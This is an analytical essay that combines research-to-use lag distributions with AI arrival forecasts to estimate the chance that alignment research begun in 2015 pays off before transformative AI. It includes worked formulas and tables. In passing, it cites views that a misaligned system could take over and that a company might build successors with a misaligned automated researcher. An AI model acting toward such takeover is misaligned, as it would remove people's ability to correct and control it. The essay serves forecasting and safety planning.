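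*Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* worked backwards from patents because nobody can know which uncited papers will be cited later. That avoids truncation but makes the result depend on how fast the field is growing. If a field's output doubles every ten years, it produced four times as many papers five years ago as it did twenty-five years ago. Today's patents will therefore cite many recent papers even if old papers are just as useful, and the lags will look short. Charniga and colleagues call the equivalent effect in a growing epidemic "dynamical bias". The lags in human-computer interaction lengthened over time, perhaps partly because there were no old papers to cite when the field was young.

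*Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (2016) studied papers that scientists ignored for years before citing them heavily. Among those that patents cited, the first patent citation came 1 to 29 years after publication, with an average of 13.7. The longest lag was for a 1984 paper on the elastic properties of polymer composites, which a patent first cited in 2013. The average lag seemed to fall by about five years between papers from the early 1980s and papers from the early 1990s. Industry may have become quicker to notice neglected work, but truncation may explain the fall instead, because the later papers had about a decade less in which to show a long lag.

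Some studies deliberately cut off the tail by counting only the citations or uses within a fixed window. A window long enough to measure influence on other scientists can be far too short to measure practical use. In *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018), almost all the papers tracked received their first citation from another paper within five years, but only 30% received their first patent citation that soon.

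### Research that never pays off

Even perfectly measured lags describe only the research that succeeds. The chance that a line of research has paid off by year t is

q × F(t)

where q is the eventual success share. If q is 30%, the baseline gives a 19% chance of a payoff within twenty years, since 0.30 × 0.64 = 0.19. However long anyone waits, the chance never exceeds 30%.

Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, followed 367 treatments from the first animal experiment. Among the treatments that reached each stage, the median time was 5 years to any human study, 7 to a randomised trial and 10 to approval. Only 14 of the 367 had been approved, so the ten-year median describes about 4% of them. They could not calculate a median for all the treatments, because fewer than half had reached a human study. For 49 treatments, the first clinical study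 came before the first published animal experiment.

Estimating q requires choosing the research before anyone knows how it turned out. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* covers 101 findings chosen this way, each from an article in a leading journal that explicitly promised a new treatment or means of prevention. By October 2002, 27 had led to at least one published randomised trial, and 19 of those had at least one trial with a favourable result. Five findings had led to a licensed treatment, and doctors were using only one of those treatments extensively.

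The success share is therefore 27%, 5% or 1%, depending on what counts as success. With so few cases, these figures are imprecise. The 95% interval for the licensed share runs from about 2% to 11%. The findings were unusually promising, so the share for ordinary basic research might well be lower. But a finding can be useful without producing the treatment its discoverers had in mind.

*The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) used a much larger sample and a less demanding standard. It linked 365,380 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2007 to later patents. Patents directly acknowledged 8.4% of the grants, and private-sector patents cited research from 31%. Patents on marketed drugs directly acknowledged under 1% of the grants and cited research from 5%.

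Li and colleagues also plotted the proportion of grants linked to a patent by each age, which is in effect q × F(t). A grant cannot lose a link once it has one, but parts of their curves fall at high ages because only the oldest grants had reached those ages, and they were linked to patents less often than later grants. The 31% probably understates the eventual share, since the youngest grants had only about five years to attract a citation before the patent data ended in 2012. It also leaves out indirect influence through other papers, although a patent citation is only weak evidence of use.

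Basic research did about as well as applied research. Within 25 years, patents had cited work from 35% of the grants aimed at a disease and 30% of those without a disease target. The second group seemed slower to contribute to drug patents, but its contribution also took longer to level off. This is some evidence against assuming a very low q for foundational work, at least in a field where many companies read the basic science.

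### Telling slow research from failed research

The five licences from the 101 findings fit a lower q with shorter lags just as well as a higher q with longer lags. The findings were about 21 years old, on average, when the study ended. If licensing follows the baseline curve, 66% of the eventual licences should have been granted by then, so the 5% observed implies a q of about 7.5%. With a median lag of 24 years and a σ of 0.85, only 44% should have been granted by then, and q would be about 11%.

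Medical statisticians have studied this problem in patients who may never relapse after treatment. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes models that divide patients into those who will eventually relapse and those who never will. The formula is also q × F(t), with relapse in place of payoff, so the "cured" patients correspond to research that never pays off. The models can separate the two groups only if follow-up outlasts the longest delays before relapse. Until then, a patient who hasn't relapsed might belong to either group.

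Mudunkotuwa and colleagues illustrate this with a leukaemia trial. After one year, the proportion of patients without a relapse or other failure was still falling steadily, with no sign of a cured group. After seven years, the proportion had levelled off. But *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that judging such a plateau by eye can lead researchers to overestimate the cured share. Someone who made the same mistake about research would take a quiet decade as the end of the payoffs and set q too low.

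*A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) counts follow-up as sufficient only when nearly all the cases that will ever have the event have already had it. One rule in the tutorial divides the share of eventual relapsers who have not yet relapsed by the share of all patients who have not relapsed, and requires the result to be below 5%. With the baseline lag curve and a q of 30%, research would need about 64 years of follow-up to meet this threshold.

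### Why medicine cannot supply q for alignment

Medical success rates depend heavily on which stage of development researchers count as success. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries in small animals, published between 1990 and 2010. About 20% of the studies led to human trials. Of 83 drugs that had reached trials, three (3.6%) won approval as the first of their kind for the injury in question, while 29 had approval for a different condition. The share for everything tested in animals would be lower than 3.6%, because those 83 drugs had already reached human trials.

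A drug needs trials and a licence before doctors can use it widely, but an AI company can try out a theorem as soon as its engineers understand it. The lenient standard of payoff is therefore closer to a patent citation or a first human trial than to a licence, which might suggest a q of around 30%. *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* found a similar rate outside medicine, with patents citing 108 of 367 neglected papers (29%) in engineering and computer science. But a patent citation requires much less than use in building or checking a frontier AI system, and only a few companies build such systems.

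Many of the reasons for failure are also specific to medicine. Ioannidis (2004), in *Materializing research promises*, suggested that basic scientists had oversimplified the causes of common diseases, while poor methods and conflicts of interest weakened clinical research. He also thought that companies mostly developed ideas they had been involved with from the start. Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, described a review of 1,026 experimental stroke treatments, in which those that went on to human testing had worked no better in animals than the rest. The share of research that succeeds depends partly on how a field chooses what to pursue, and alignment researchers and AI companies choose differently from drug developers.

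The unit of counting matters too. The medical studies counted findings, treatments or grants, whereas L and q refer to a whole line of research, which may produce dozens of papers. If ten papers each had an independent 5% chance of being used, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one was used. But the papers in one line aren't independent, and they may all go unused if they all assume a kind of AI that nobody builds.

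Foundational alignment research in the 2010s had only a handful of such lines, and many shared assumptions about what advanced AI would look like. With so few cases, q is a degree of belief about particular ideas. Reasonable people can start from very different values of q, but it should fall as years pass without a payoff.

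## Turning AI forecasts into a distribution of deadlines

The lag curve is one of the two distributions the calculation needs. The other is for the deadline, T, and it has to come from forecasts, because there is no history of transformative AI to measure. Forecasters usually give calendar years, while T counts from the start of the research, so the conversion is

T = A − S − m

where A is the year the AI arrives, S is the year the research started and m is the adoption margin. The margin is the time between the first use of a result and the point when it can shape the AI that matters. If the AI arrives in 2038, the research began in 2015 and the margin is one year, T is 22. Repeating the subtraction for each percentile of a forecast gives the percentiles of T.

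The right margin depends on the kind of result. A company could adopt a test for dangerous behaviour a few weeks before it releases a system. A new way of specifying an AI's goals has to be ready before the company trains the system, and perhaps before it plans the training. An idea also needs time to spread if the company that first uses it is not the one that builds transformative AI, which may happen. For a book, Ord allowed a year or more after publication in his Forethought essay. The worked examples use one year, which is a guess and probably low for deep theory. A lag measured up to widespread use, as in some of the medical and energy studies, already includes most of this time, so subtracting the full margin would count most of it twice.

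### Choosing the milestone

Forecasters use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and similar terms for quite different events. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) pointed out that the *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, made up of experts and skilled forecasters, defines AGI as AI that outdoes the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a human costs. Coefficient Giving, a funder, described a similar milestone in which a machine matches the median paid worker in 95% of occupations after at most six months of training, but can cost up to 10,000 times as much as the worker. An AI could meet the funder's definition years before it was good and cheap enough to meet the panel's.

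The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts several milestones in sequence. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines two of them. An Automated Coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone falls between these two and is reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

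Ord prefers a later milestone, transformative AI. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he called it "the deadline for alignment", because by then a misaligned system could take over. But the deadline for alignment theory could come earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company using a misaligned Superhuman AI Researcher to build its successors would leave everyone in an extremely bad position. If that is right, the deadline is the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher, and a forecast for transformative AI would set it too late.

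Ord also described a delay in the other direction. A newly trained superintelligent system might resemble a brilliant new graduate, and could need six months to twenty years to reach senior-level performance, depending on the job. That would postpone the transformation of the economy. But the system would already be trained, so the delay might do little for alignment research unless developers could still correct the system during those years.

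The worked examples use transformative AI as the milestone. Readers who think the automated researcher is the real deadline can add the gap between the two milestones to the adoption margin.

### What forecasters expected when the research began

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence". By this they meant a machine that could do most people's jobs no worse than an ordinary person would. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied, and their median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The 29 respondents from a list of the most-cited AI authors gave a median of 2050 for the 50% chance.

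Some individual answers were far later. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, and the late answers raised the mean year for a 50% chance to 2081. For the 90% chance, 28 people ticked "never". The median respondent gave a 10% probability that superintelligence would follow this milestone within two years, and 75% that it would follow within thirty. Respondents might therefore have expected transformative AI well after 2040.

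For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 using a stricter definition, which required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45, which puts the median at 2061. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected the milestone in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America.

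In a 2016 poll of fellows of the main American AI association, nobody expected superintelligence within ten years. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, reports that 67.5% of those who answered thought it was more than 25 years away and 25% thought it would never come. So a theorist who started in 2015 had reason to expect that superintelligence was decades away. With a one-year margin, the median T is 24 years in the 2012–13 survey and 45 years in the 2016 survey.

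None of these medians is very firm, because small changes in wording moved them a long way. When Grace's team asked some researchers about every *occupation* instead of every task, which sounds nearly the same, the median rose from 45 years to 122. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the same team's 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, in which the median was 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. Half the respondents named years for fixed probabilities, and their median for every task was 17 years away. The others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their median was 34 years away.

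Turning survey answers into one curve also takes some judgement. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) separates fitting a curve to each person's answers from combining the curves. Grace's team fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers, then averaged the probabilities for each year. This preserves the disagreement between respondents. If one person is sure of 2030 and another is sure of 2070, the average gives each date a 50% chance, whereas taking the midpoint of their dates would give 2050, which neither of them expects.

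### Forecasts in 2026

In March 2026, Ord gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He repeated the median in July, when he also said he could not rule out arrival within nine months.

Ord's median is close to the 2040 of Müller and Bostrom's survey, but it is about ten years earlier than the survey's answers would imply today. Suppose someone had adopted the survey's three median answers in 2013 and had since learned only that the AI had not arrived by 2026. Linear interpolation between those answers puts about a fifth of the probability in years that have now passed. Removing it moves the median to about 2048. Ord's date is also for a more demanding milestone.

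Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI and a prominent sceptic of short timelines, has a median of 2040 for full automation. The podcaster Patel (2026) reported this in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, after a November debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Ord's essay puts Erdil's earlier median for automating remote work at 2045. The LEAP panel's median was later still, at 2050, in a survey carried out in April and May.

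At the short end, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, gives median forecasts for the Automated Coder of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). In November the project moved its forecasts earlier again, mainly because of a new estimate of the pace of AI research by the evaluator METR. All the authors now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

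Forecasts from the 2010s help in judging whether it was sensible to begin research in 2015. Estimating the chance that this research will still pay off in time requires current forecasts.

### How wide should the distribution be?

Ord has two main arguments for a broad distribution. Well-informed people from different fields still disagree by decades, and none of them has good grounds for assuming that the others are wrong. Many individual forecasters are also very uncertain. Every 80% interval in the leading estimates that Epoch AI collected in 2023 was at least fifty years wide.

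The history of the forecasts supports him too. They have changed a lot, sometimes within a few months, and may well change again. Within five years, the average time to AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about fifty years to about five. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model. Three months later, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

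Technical uncertainty is another reason to keep a long tail. Ord thinks much depends on whether AI can reach the highest levels through many small improvements or needs rare new ideas, and he does not think current systems have shown they can produce such ideas. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Narayanan (2026) takes seriously the possibility of AI improving itself but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. On that view, even a highly capable system might take years to change civilisation.

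The best evidence for shorter timelines is how badly people have recently underestimated AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected progress to be slower than it was. Superforecasters, who have the best records in geopolitics, were among the furthest off. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

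These misses are a reason to give less weight to the LEAP panel's forecast of 2050, especially since its members made some of the predictions Todd scored. The November update adds several extrapolations that put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One extends the recent trend in how much of Anthropic's research and development is automated. Patel (2026) defends a similar view in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* and expects superintelligence by 2030.

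But Todd's scores are mostly for benchmarks, company revenue and the length of tasks AI can do. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, which matters for a milestone defined by changes to civilisation. The November forecasters were surprised as well. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much as they now think it has, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three. A surprise that large is a good reason to expect AI sooner, but a poor reason to be confident about the year. Todd's evidence justifies moving a good deal of probability into the next few years, but it does much less to rule out the 2040s and beyond.

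### Two distributions for the worked examples

Since this disagreement is unresolved, the worked examples use two distributions, called broad and short. Each consists of five equally likely arrival times, counted in years after 2026:

- **Broad:** 3, 7, 12, 27 and 100 years
- **Short:** 1, 1, 2, 4 and 14 years

Both are illustrations. The five times are the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles, and each represents the fifth of the probability centred on it. The table converts them into deadlines for research begun in 2015, with a margin of one year.

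| Percentile | Broad: AI arrives | Broad: T | Short: AI arrives | Short: T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2029 | 13 years | 2027 | 11 years |
| 30th | 2033 | 17 years | 2027 | 11 years |
| 50th | 2038 | 22 years | 2028 | 12 years |
| 70th | 2053 | 37 years | 2030 | 14 years |
| 90th | 2126 | 110 years | 2040 | 24 years |

A T of 11 years corresponds to 2026, so for two of the five short arrival times, a result must already be in use. With a three-year margin, the deadline would have passed before 2026 for three of the five.

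The broad distribution takes its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles from Ord. The values 7 and 27 are interpolated. As a rough check, a straight line between the first two points gives a 20% chance within five years, which matches the 1 in 5 in Ord's essay.

The short distribution is loosely based on the November update. It gives a 40% chance of arrival by the end of 2027, within the authors' range of 35–65% for TED-AI, and a 60% chance by the end of 2028, consistent with Kokotajlo's "higher than 50%" in the debate. The later points are judgements, and published forecasts for the Automated Coder differ widely.

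| Forecast | Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Transformative AI | 2029 | 2038 | 2126 |
| Short | Transformative AI | 2027 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated Coder | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
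| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2027 | 2047 | Not given |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 survey | Most professions | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The short distribution has a longer tail than Kokotajlo's forecast but a shorter one than Halstead's or Lifland's, even though all three were forecasting an earlier milestone. The short distribution is therefore a fairly severe test for slow research. Erdil's views fall between the short and broad distributions. His median is near the broad distribution's, but his 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 is at least double the broad distribution's probability of transformative AI by then.

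### How a deliberate slowdown would move the deadline

Most of these forecasts leave out the possibility that people decide to slow down. The August forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, and the November ones assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The short distribution keeps that assumption.

Slowing AI development was a serious proposal by late 2026. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues called for companies to pause or substantially "pace" frontier development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence until society finds a compelling case for lifting it. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

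If a slowdown starts before the AI arrives and delays it by d years, it adds d years to T. If there is only a probability p that it happens, the chance that AI arrives within t years becomes

(1 − p) × G(t) + p × G(t − d)

where G is the cumulative distribution without a slowdown. On the short distribution, there is an 80% chance of arrival within four years. With a 25% chance of a five-year delay, that falls to 60%, since 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 and the delayed cases all arrive later.

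A slowdown may delay transformative AI by less time than the slowdown lasts. Ord warns that computing power could accumulate during a moratorium and that many developers could gather just below the limit, ready to race when it ended. A five-year moratorium might then postpone transformative AI by only three years. But he also thinks a long moratorium could become normal, discourage speculative investment and get easier to maintain. A slowdown that began in 2028 would be too late for the two short timelines in which AI arrives in 2027.

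*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that each year of delay in AI cuts the risk of catastrophe by about one percentage point, assuming that alignment research makes steady progress and would need about fifty years to remove a 50% risk. The paper weighs this benefit against other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that an aligned superintelligence might have prevented. For a single line of research, the benefit would be less even, because an extra year helps only if the research pays off within that year. The value of a delay therefore depends on how many lines of research were about to pay off.

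## Calculating the chance that research pays off in time

Combining the lag curve with the deadlines takes only multiplication and addition. In the earlier example with three dates for each event, the research had chances of 0, 2/3 and 2/3 of being in time for the three AI dates. The average of these chances is 4/9, which matches the result from counting cases.

### The formula

With a full lag curve, F, the steps are:

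1. Take one possible deadline, T.
2. Find F(T), the chance that the lag is shorter than T.
3. Multiply it by w(T), the probability of that deadline.
4. Do the same for every other possible deadline and add up the results.
5. Multiply the total by q, because some research never pays off.

In symbols,

on-time probability = q × Σ w(T) × F(T)

If the deadline can fall at any moment, the sum becomes an integral, q × ∫ F(t) g(t) dt, where g(t) is the probability density of the deadline at time t.

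Reliability engineers use the same calculation to find the chance that a component survives. The component's strength and the stress on it are both uncertain, and it survives if the strength is greater. Here the deadline corresponds to the strength and the lag to the stress. Auburn University's *Interference Theory for Stress and Strength*, a set of notes based on a reliability textbook, derives the formula in two ways. The first takes each possible stress and finds the chance that the strength exceeds it. The second, which the steps above follow, takes each possible strength and finds the chance that the stress falls below it. Both give the same answer, and both assume that strength and stress are independent.

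One easy check is to give the lag and the deadline the same distribution. Neither is then more likely to be larger, so the research has a 50% chance of being in time, before multiplying by q. *Transmuted logistic-exponential distribution* (2026) confirms the 50% figure for the family of distributions it introduces.

### A shortcut for two lognormals

If the lag and the deadline are both lognormal, a one-line formula can replace the sum. *Stress-Strength Reliability Under Multivariate Log-Normal Setup and Its Application* (Goswami and Seal, 2025) notes that engineers widely use lognormal distributions to model stress and strength.

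The research is in time if T is greater than L, which is the same as ln T − ln L being greater than zero. Both logarithms follow bell curves, so their difference does too. Its mean is ln mT − ln mL, where mT and mL are the medians. If L and T are independent, its variance is σL² + σT². (If they tend to move together, the variance is smaller, by twice their covariance on the log scale.) Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives

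on-time probability = q × Φ((ln mT − ln mL) ÷ √(σL² + σT²))

The chance that research pays off in time depends on the gap between the medians relative to their combined spread. In an example from Auburn University, a component has a median strength of 8.1 and faces a median stress of 5.5, with spreads of 0.07 and 0.15. Its strength is typically only about one and a half times the stress, but it has a 99% chance of surviving because both quantities are so predictable. Research lags and AI forecasts have spreads of around 0.8 to 1, so even a large gap between their medians gives much less assurance that research will pay off in time.

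### The view from 2015

This calculation uses the baseline curve for the lag, with a median of 15 years and a σ of 0.8. For the deadline, it uses a median of 45 years, from the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, and a σ of 1.0.

1. The difference between the logarithms of the medians is ln 45 − ln 15 = ln 3 = 1.099.
2. The combined spread is √(0.8² + 1.0²) = √1.64 = 1.281.
3. Dividing gives 1.099 ÷ 1.281 = 0.858.
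4. Φ(0.858) is about 0.80.

So research that would eventually pay off had about an 80% chance of doing so in time. With a q of 50%, the overall chance of paying off in time was 40%.

The deadline was typically three times the lag, but one in five successful lines of research would still have been late. A 90% chance of paying off in time would have required a median deadline of about 77 years, and the 99% chance in the engineering example would have required almost 300 years.

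The σ of 1.0 is a judgement. It puts the 10th percentile of the deadline at about twelve and a half years, later than the survey's answer of nine years. A σ of 1.26 would match that answer and lower the on-time probability slightly, to 77%. The choice of survey matters more. Müller and Bostrom's survey implies a median deadline of 24 years and a σ of about 0.9, which give an on-time probability of 65%. Someone who started foundational work in 2015 could reasonably have thought that success, if it came at all, would probably come in time.

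### The view from 2026

The broad and short distributions aren't lognormal, so they need the full sum. In that sum, step 3 multiplies every F(T) by one fifth. The table uses the same 2015 start and one-year adoption margin as before. The last column, which the next part explains, covers only research that had not paid off by 2026.

| Timelines | AI arrives | T | Chance of being in time | Chance if no payoff by 2026 |
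|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 2029 | 13 years | 43% | 12% |
| Broad | 2033 | 17 years | 56% | 33% |
| Broad | 2038 | 22 years | 68% | 51% |
| Broad | 2053 | 37 years | 87% | 80% |
| Broad | 2126 | 110 years | 99% | 99% |
| **Broad** | **Average** | | **71%** | **55%** |
| Short | 2027 | 11 years | 35% | 0% |
| Short | 2027 | 11 years | 35% | 0% |
| Short | 2028 | 12 years | 39% | 6% |
| Short | 2030 | 14 years | 47% | 18% |
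| Short | 2040 | 24 years | 72% | 57% |
| **Short** | **Average** | | **46%** | **16%** |

All these figures assume that q, the chance that the research would eventually pay off, is 1. On that assumption, the average chance that it pays off in time is about 71% on broad timelines and 46% on short ones. Without the one-year margin, the averages would be 73% and 49%.

This calculation uses the same lag curve as the 2015 one, so the fall from 80% comes entirely from the newer AI forecasts. The median deadline is now 22 years on broad timelines and 12 on short ones, down from 45. Short timelines cut the median deadline by almost three quarters but the on-time probability by less than half. This is because the baseline curve gives a fair chance of a lag under eleven years, which is short enough to meet any of these median deadlines.

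### Research that has not paid off yet

Many of the successes in those averages should already have happened. F(11) is 0.35, so about 35% of the lines that would ever pay off should have done so by 2026. For a line that hasn't, the short lags are no longer possible, and the right comparison is with the lags that remain:

chance of being in time = (F(T) − F(11)) ÷ (1 − F(11))

If T is 11 or less, the chance is zero, because the deadline has already arrived and the research has not paid off. For a deadline of 22 years, the chance is (0.68 − 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.35), or about 51%.

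If 1,000 lines of research all began in 2015 and would all pay off eventually, about 349 would have done so by 2026, leaving 651. On broad timelines, 708 of the 1,000 pay off in time, so 359 of those successes are still to come, or 55% of the 651. On short timelines, only 455 pay off in time and 106 are still to come, or 16% of the 651. With no adoption margin, the chances would be 58% on broad timelines and 22% on short ones.

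On short timelines, the average now depends heavily on the case in which AI arrives in 2040, which has only a fifth of the probability but supplies about 70% of the remaining chance of being in time. A calculation that used only the median arrival date, 2028, would give 6% instead of 16%. Even someone who thinks early AI more likely would therefore expect a slow line of research to be useful mainly if AI arrives later than expected.

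### How waiting lowers q

The 55% and 16% still apply only if the research eventually pays off. Eleven years without a payoff is also some evidence that it never will.

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied the same kind of reasoning with a lost letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and it is equally likely to be in any of them. If someone opens the drawers one by one and the first four are empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls to 67%. After seven empty drawers, it is 33%. The chance falls because each empty drawer is more likely if the letter isn't in the desk.

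The same rule, Bayes' theorem, applies to research. With a starting value of q, the updated value after eleven years without a payoff is

q × (1 − F(11)) ÷ (1 − q × F(11))

The numerator is the chance that the research will pay off but has not done so yet. The denominator is the chance that it has not paid off yet for any reason. The same expression appears in medical cure models, and *Dynamic Prediction in Mixture Cure Models* (Cipriani, Alfò and Signorelli, 2026) uses it to estimate the chance that a patient who has not relapsed is still at risk.

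Suppose q is 50% and 1,000 research lines began in 2015. Of these, 500 will never pay off, about 175 have paid off by 2026, and about 325 will pay off later. So about 825 lines have not paid off by 2026, and 39% of them eventually will. About 179 of the 825 (22%) will pay off in time on broad timelines, and about 53 (6%) on short timelines. Without the adoption margin, the percentages would be 23% and 9%.

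Other starting values give quite different answers:

| q in 2015 | q in 2026 if no payoff | In time, broad | In time, short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| 30% | 22% | 12% | 4% |
| 50% | 39% | 22% | 6% |
| 80% | 72% | 40% | 12% |
| 100% | 100% | 55% | 16% |

The last row shows the effect of setting q at 100%. Falk and colleagues give the example of Sherlock Holmes, who is sure that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl and grows more hopeful about the next bust each time he smashes an empty one. If he really is certain, no number of empty busts can change his mind. Similarly, someone who starts with q at 100% will never lower it, however long the research goes without results.

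In the desk problem, the chance of finding the letter in the *next* drawer rises from 10% at the start to 33% for the last drawer, although the chance that the letter is in the desk keeps falling. That rise depends on the desk having a last drawer. The baseline lag curve has no final year by which all successful research must have paid off, so the wait so far doesn't make a payoff due, though researchers might feel that a breakthrough must be close after so many years of work. With a starting q of 50%, the chance of a payoff in the next year climbs to about 2.6% around the ninth year, then declines. It is 2.5% in 2026 and will be 1.7% after twenty years.

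#### How much a quiet decade proves

The estimate falls only from 50% to 39% because a line that will succeed has a 65% chance of taking more than eleven years. If the usual lag were longer, the same wait would be even weaker evidence of failure. Several lines without a payoff are stronger evidence than one, but perhaps weaker than people expect. With six independent lines and a q of 50% for each, there would be a 32% chance that none had paid off by 2026.

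When lines of research share assumptions, a lack of payoffs from some can also lower the estimated chances of the others. Suppose someone thinks foundational alignment research is equally likely to be a promising field, where q is 80%, or a poor one, where q is 20%. If six lines all went eleven years without a payoff, the probability that the field is poor would rise to 82%. The chance that any particular line would eventually pay off would fall to 24%, compared with 39% for a line judged alone. This case is hypothetical, and the actual record may be better.

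Forecasters have applied the same logic to AI itself. Open Philanthropy, a funder, estimated when AGI would arrive by comparing it with other difficult projects, then adjusted for the fact that nobody had built it by the end of 2020. The most sophisticated version of the estimate started with several probability distributions and gave less weight to those that had made earlier success more likely. The example with the two kinds of field updates q in the same way.

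However, the update is only as reliable as the lag curve it uses. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, show that a quiet period can be badly misleading. They simulated patients whose risk rose and fell in waves, so that relapses came in bursts with almost none in between. Every patient would eventually have relapsed, so the true cured share was zero. But when the study ended during a lull, the standard tests indicated that some patients were permanently cured, and the model estimated their share at about 55%. With a longer follow-up that ended during the next lull, the estimate was still 25%.

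Payoffs from alignment theory could plausibly come in bursts too. Several results might become usable at about the same time, once someone built the kind of system MIRI's theorists were waiting for. A decade without payoffs before such a system exists would then be weak evidence about q, but it would leave less time before the deadline, so the chance of a payoff in time could fall even if q didn't.

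### Which question each figure answers

The results range from 80% to 6% because the calculations estimate different things from different information. The table uses a q of 50% for every result that depends on q.

| Question | Broad | Short | With no margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the lines begun in 2015 that will ever pay off, how many will do so in time? | 71% | 46% | 73% and 49% |
| If a line has not paid off by 2026 but eventually will, will it be in time? | 55% | 16% | 58% and 22% |
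| If a line has not paid off by 2026 and may never do so, will it pay off in time? | 22% | 6% | 23% and 9% |

To judge whether people in 2015 made a reasonable bet on timing, use of the 80% figure is appropriate because it relies only on forecasts from about that time. Someone assessing the whole generation of research today should use the top row, multiplied by q, because it includes any early successes. A funder deciding whether to continue a project that has not yet paid off should use the bottom row, because the top row also counts successes that other research has already had.

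The middle row mainly helps separate two disagreements. Two people might both give a project a 20% chance, one because she thinks the idea is probably wrong and the other because he thinks AI will arrive too soon. A longer deadline would raise his estimate much more than hers.

Putter and Andersen criticise medical researchers for confusing questions of this kind. They studied 1,406 leukaemia patients who had received bone marrow transplants, of whom 154 relapsed and 343 died without relapsing. A cure model treats those deaths as if doctors had lost touch with the patients, so it estimates how many would relapse if nobody died without relapsing. Its estimates were too high for the real world. Similarly, q describes a world with no deadline, so treating it as the chance of success would ignore the possibility that transformative AI comes first. However, research might still pay off after the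 deadline, whereas a dead patient can't relapse. In Forethought's essay, Ord expects plans that mature after transformative AI to be "significantly disrupted", but not necessarily worthless.

### The closest published calculation

Apart Research, an AI safety group, published a similar comparison in 2022, in *Safety timelines: how long will it take to solve alignment?* It began with a meeting in London, where fourteen people drew their forecasts for AGI on a whiteboard and then tried to do the same for a solution to alignment. Very few had thought about when alignment would be solved, and those who gave a date arrived at 2037.

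The group turned that into a bell curve with a mean of 2037 and a standard deviation of ten years. It drew random dates from this curve and from Metaculus's forecast for a weak form of AGI, and the solution came first 58.73% of the time. With enough draws, this method gives the same result as calculating the sum directly.

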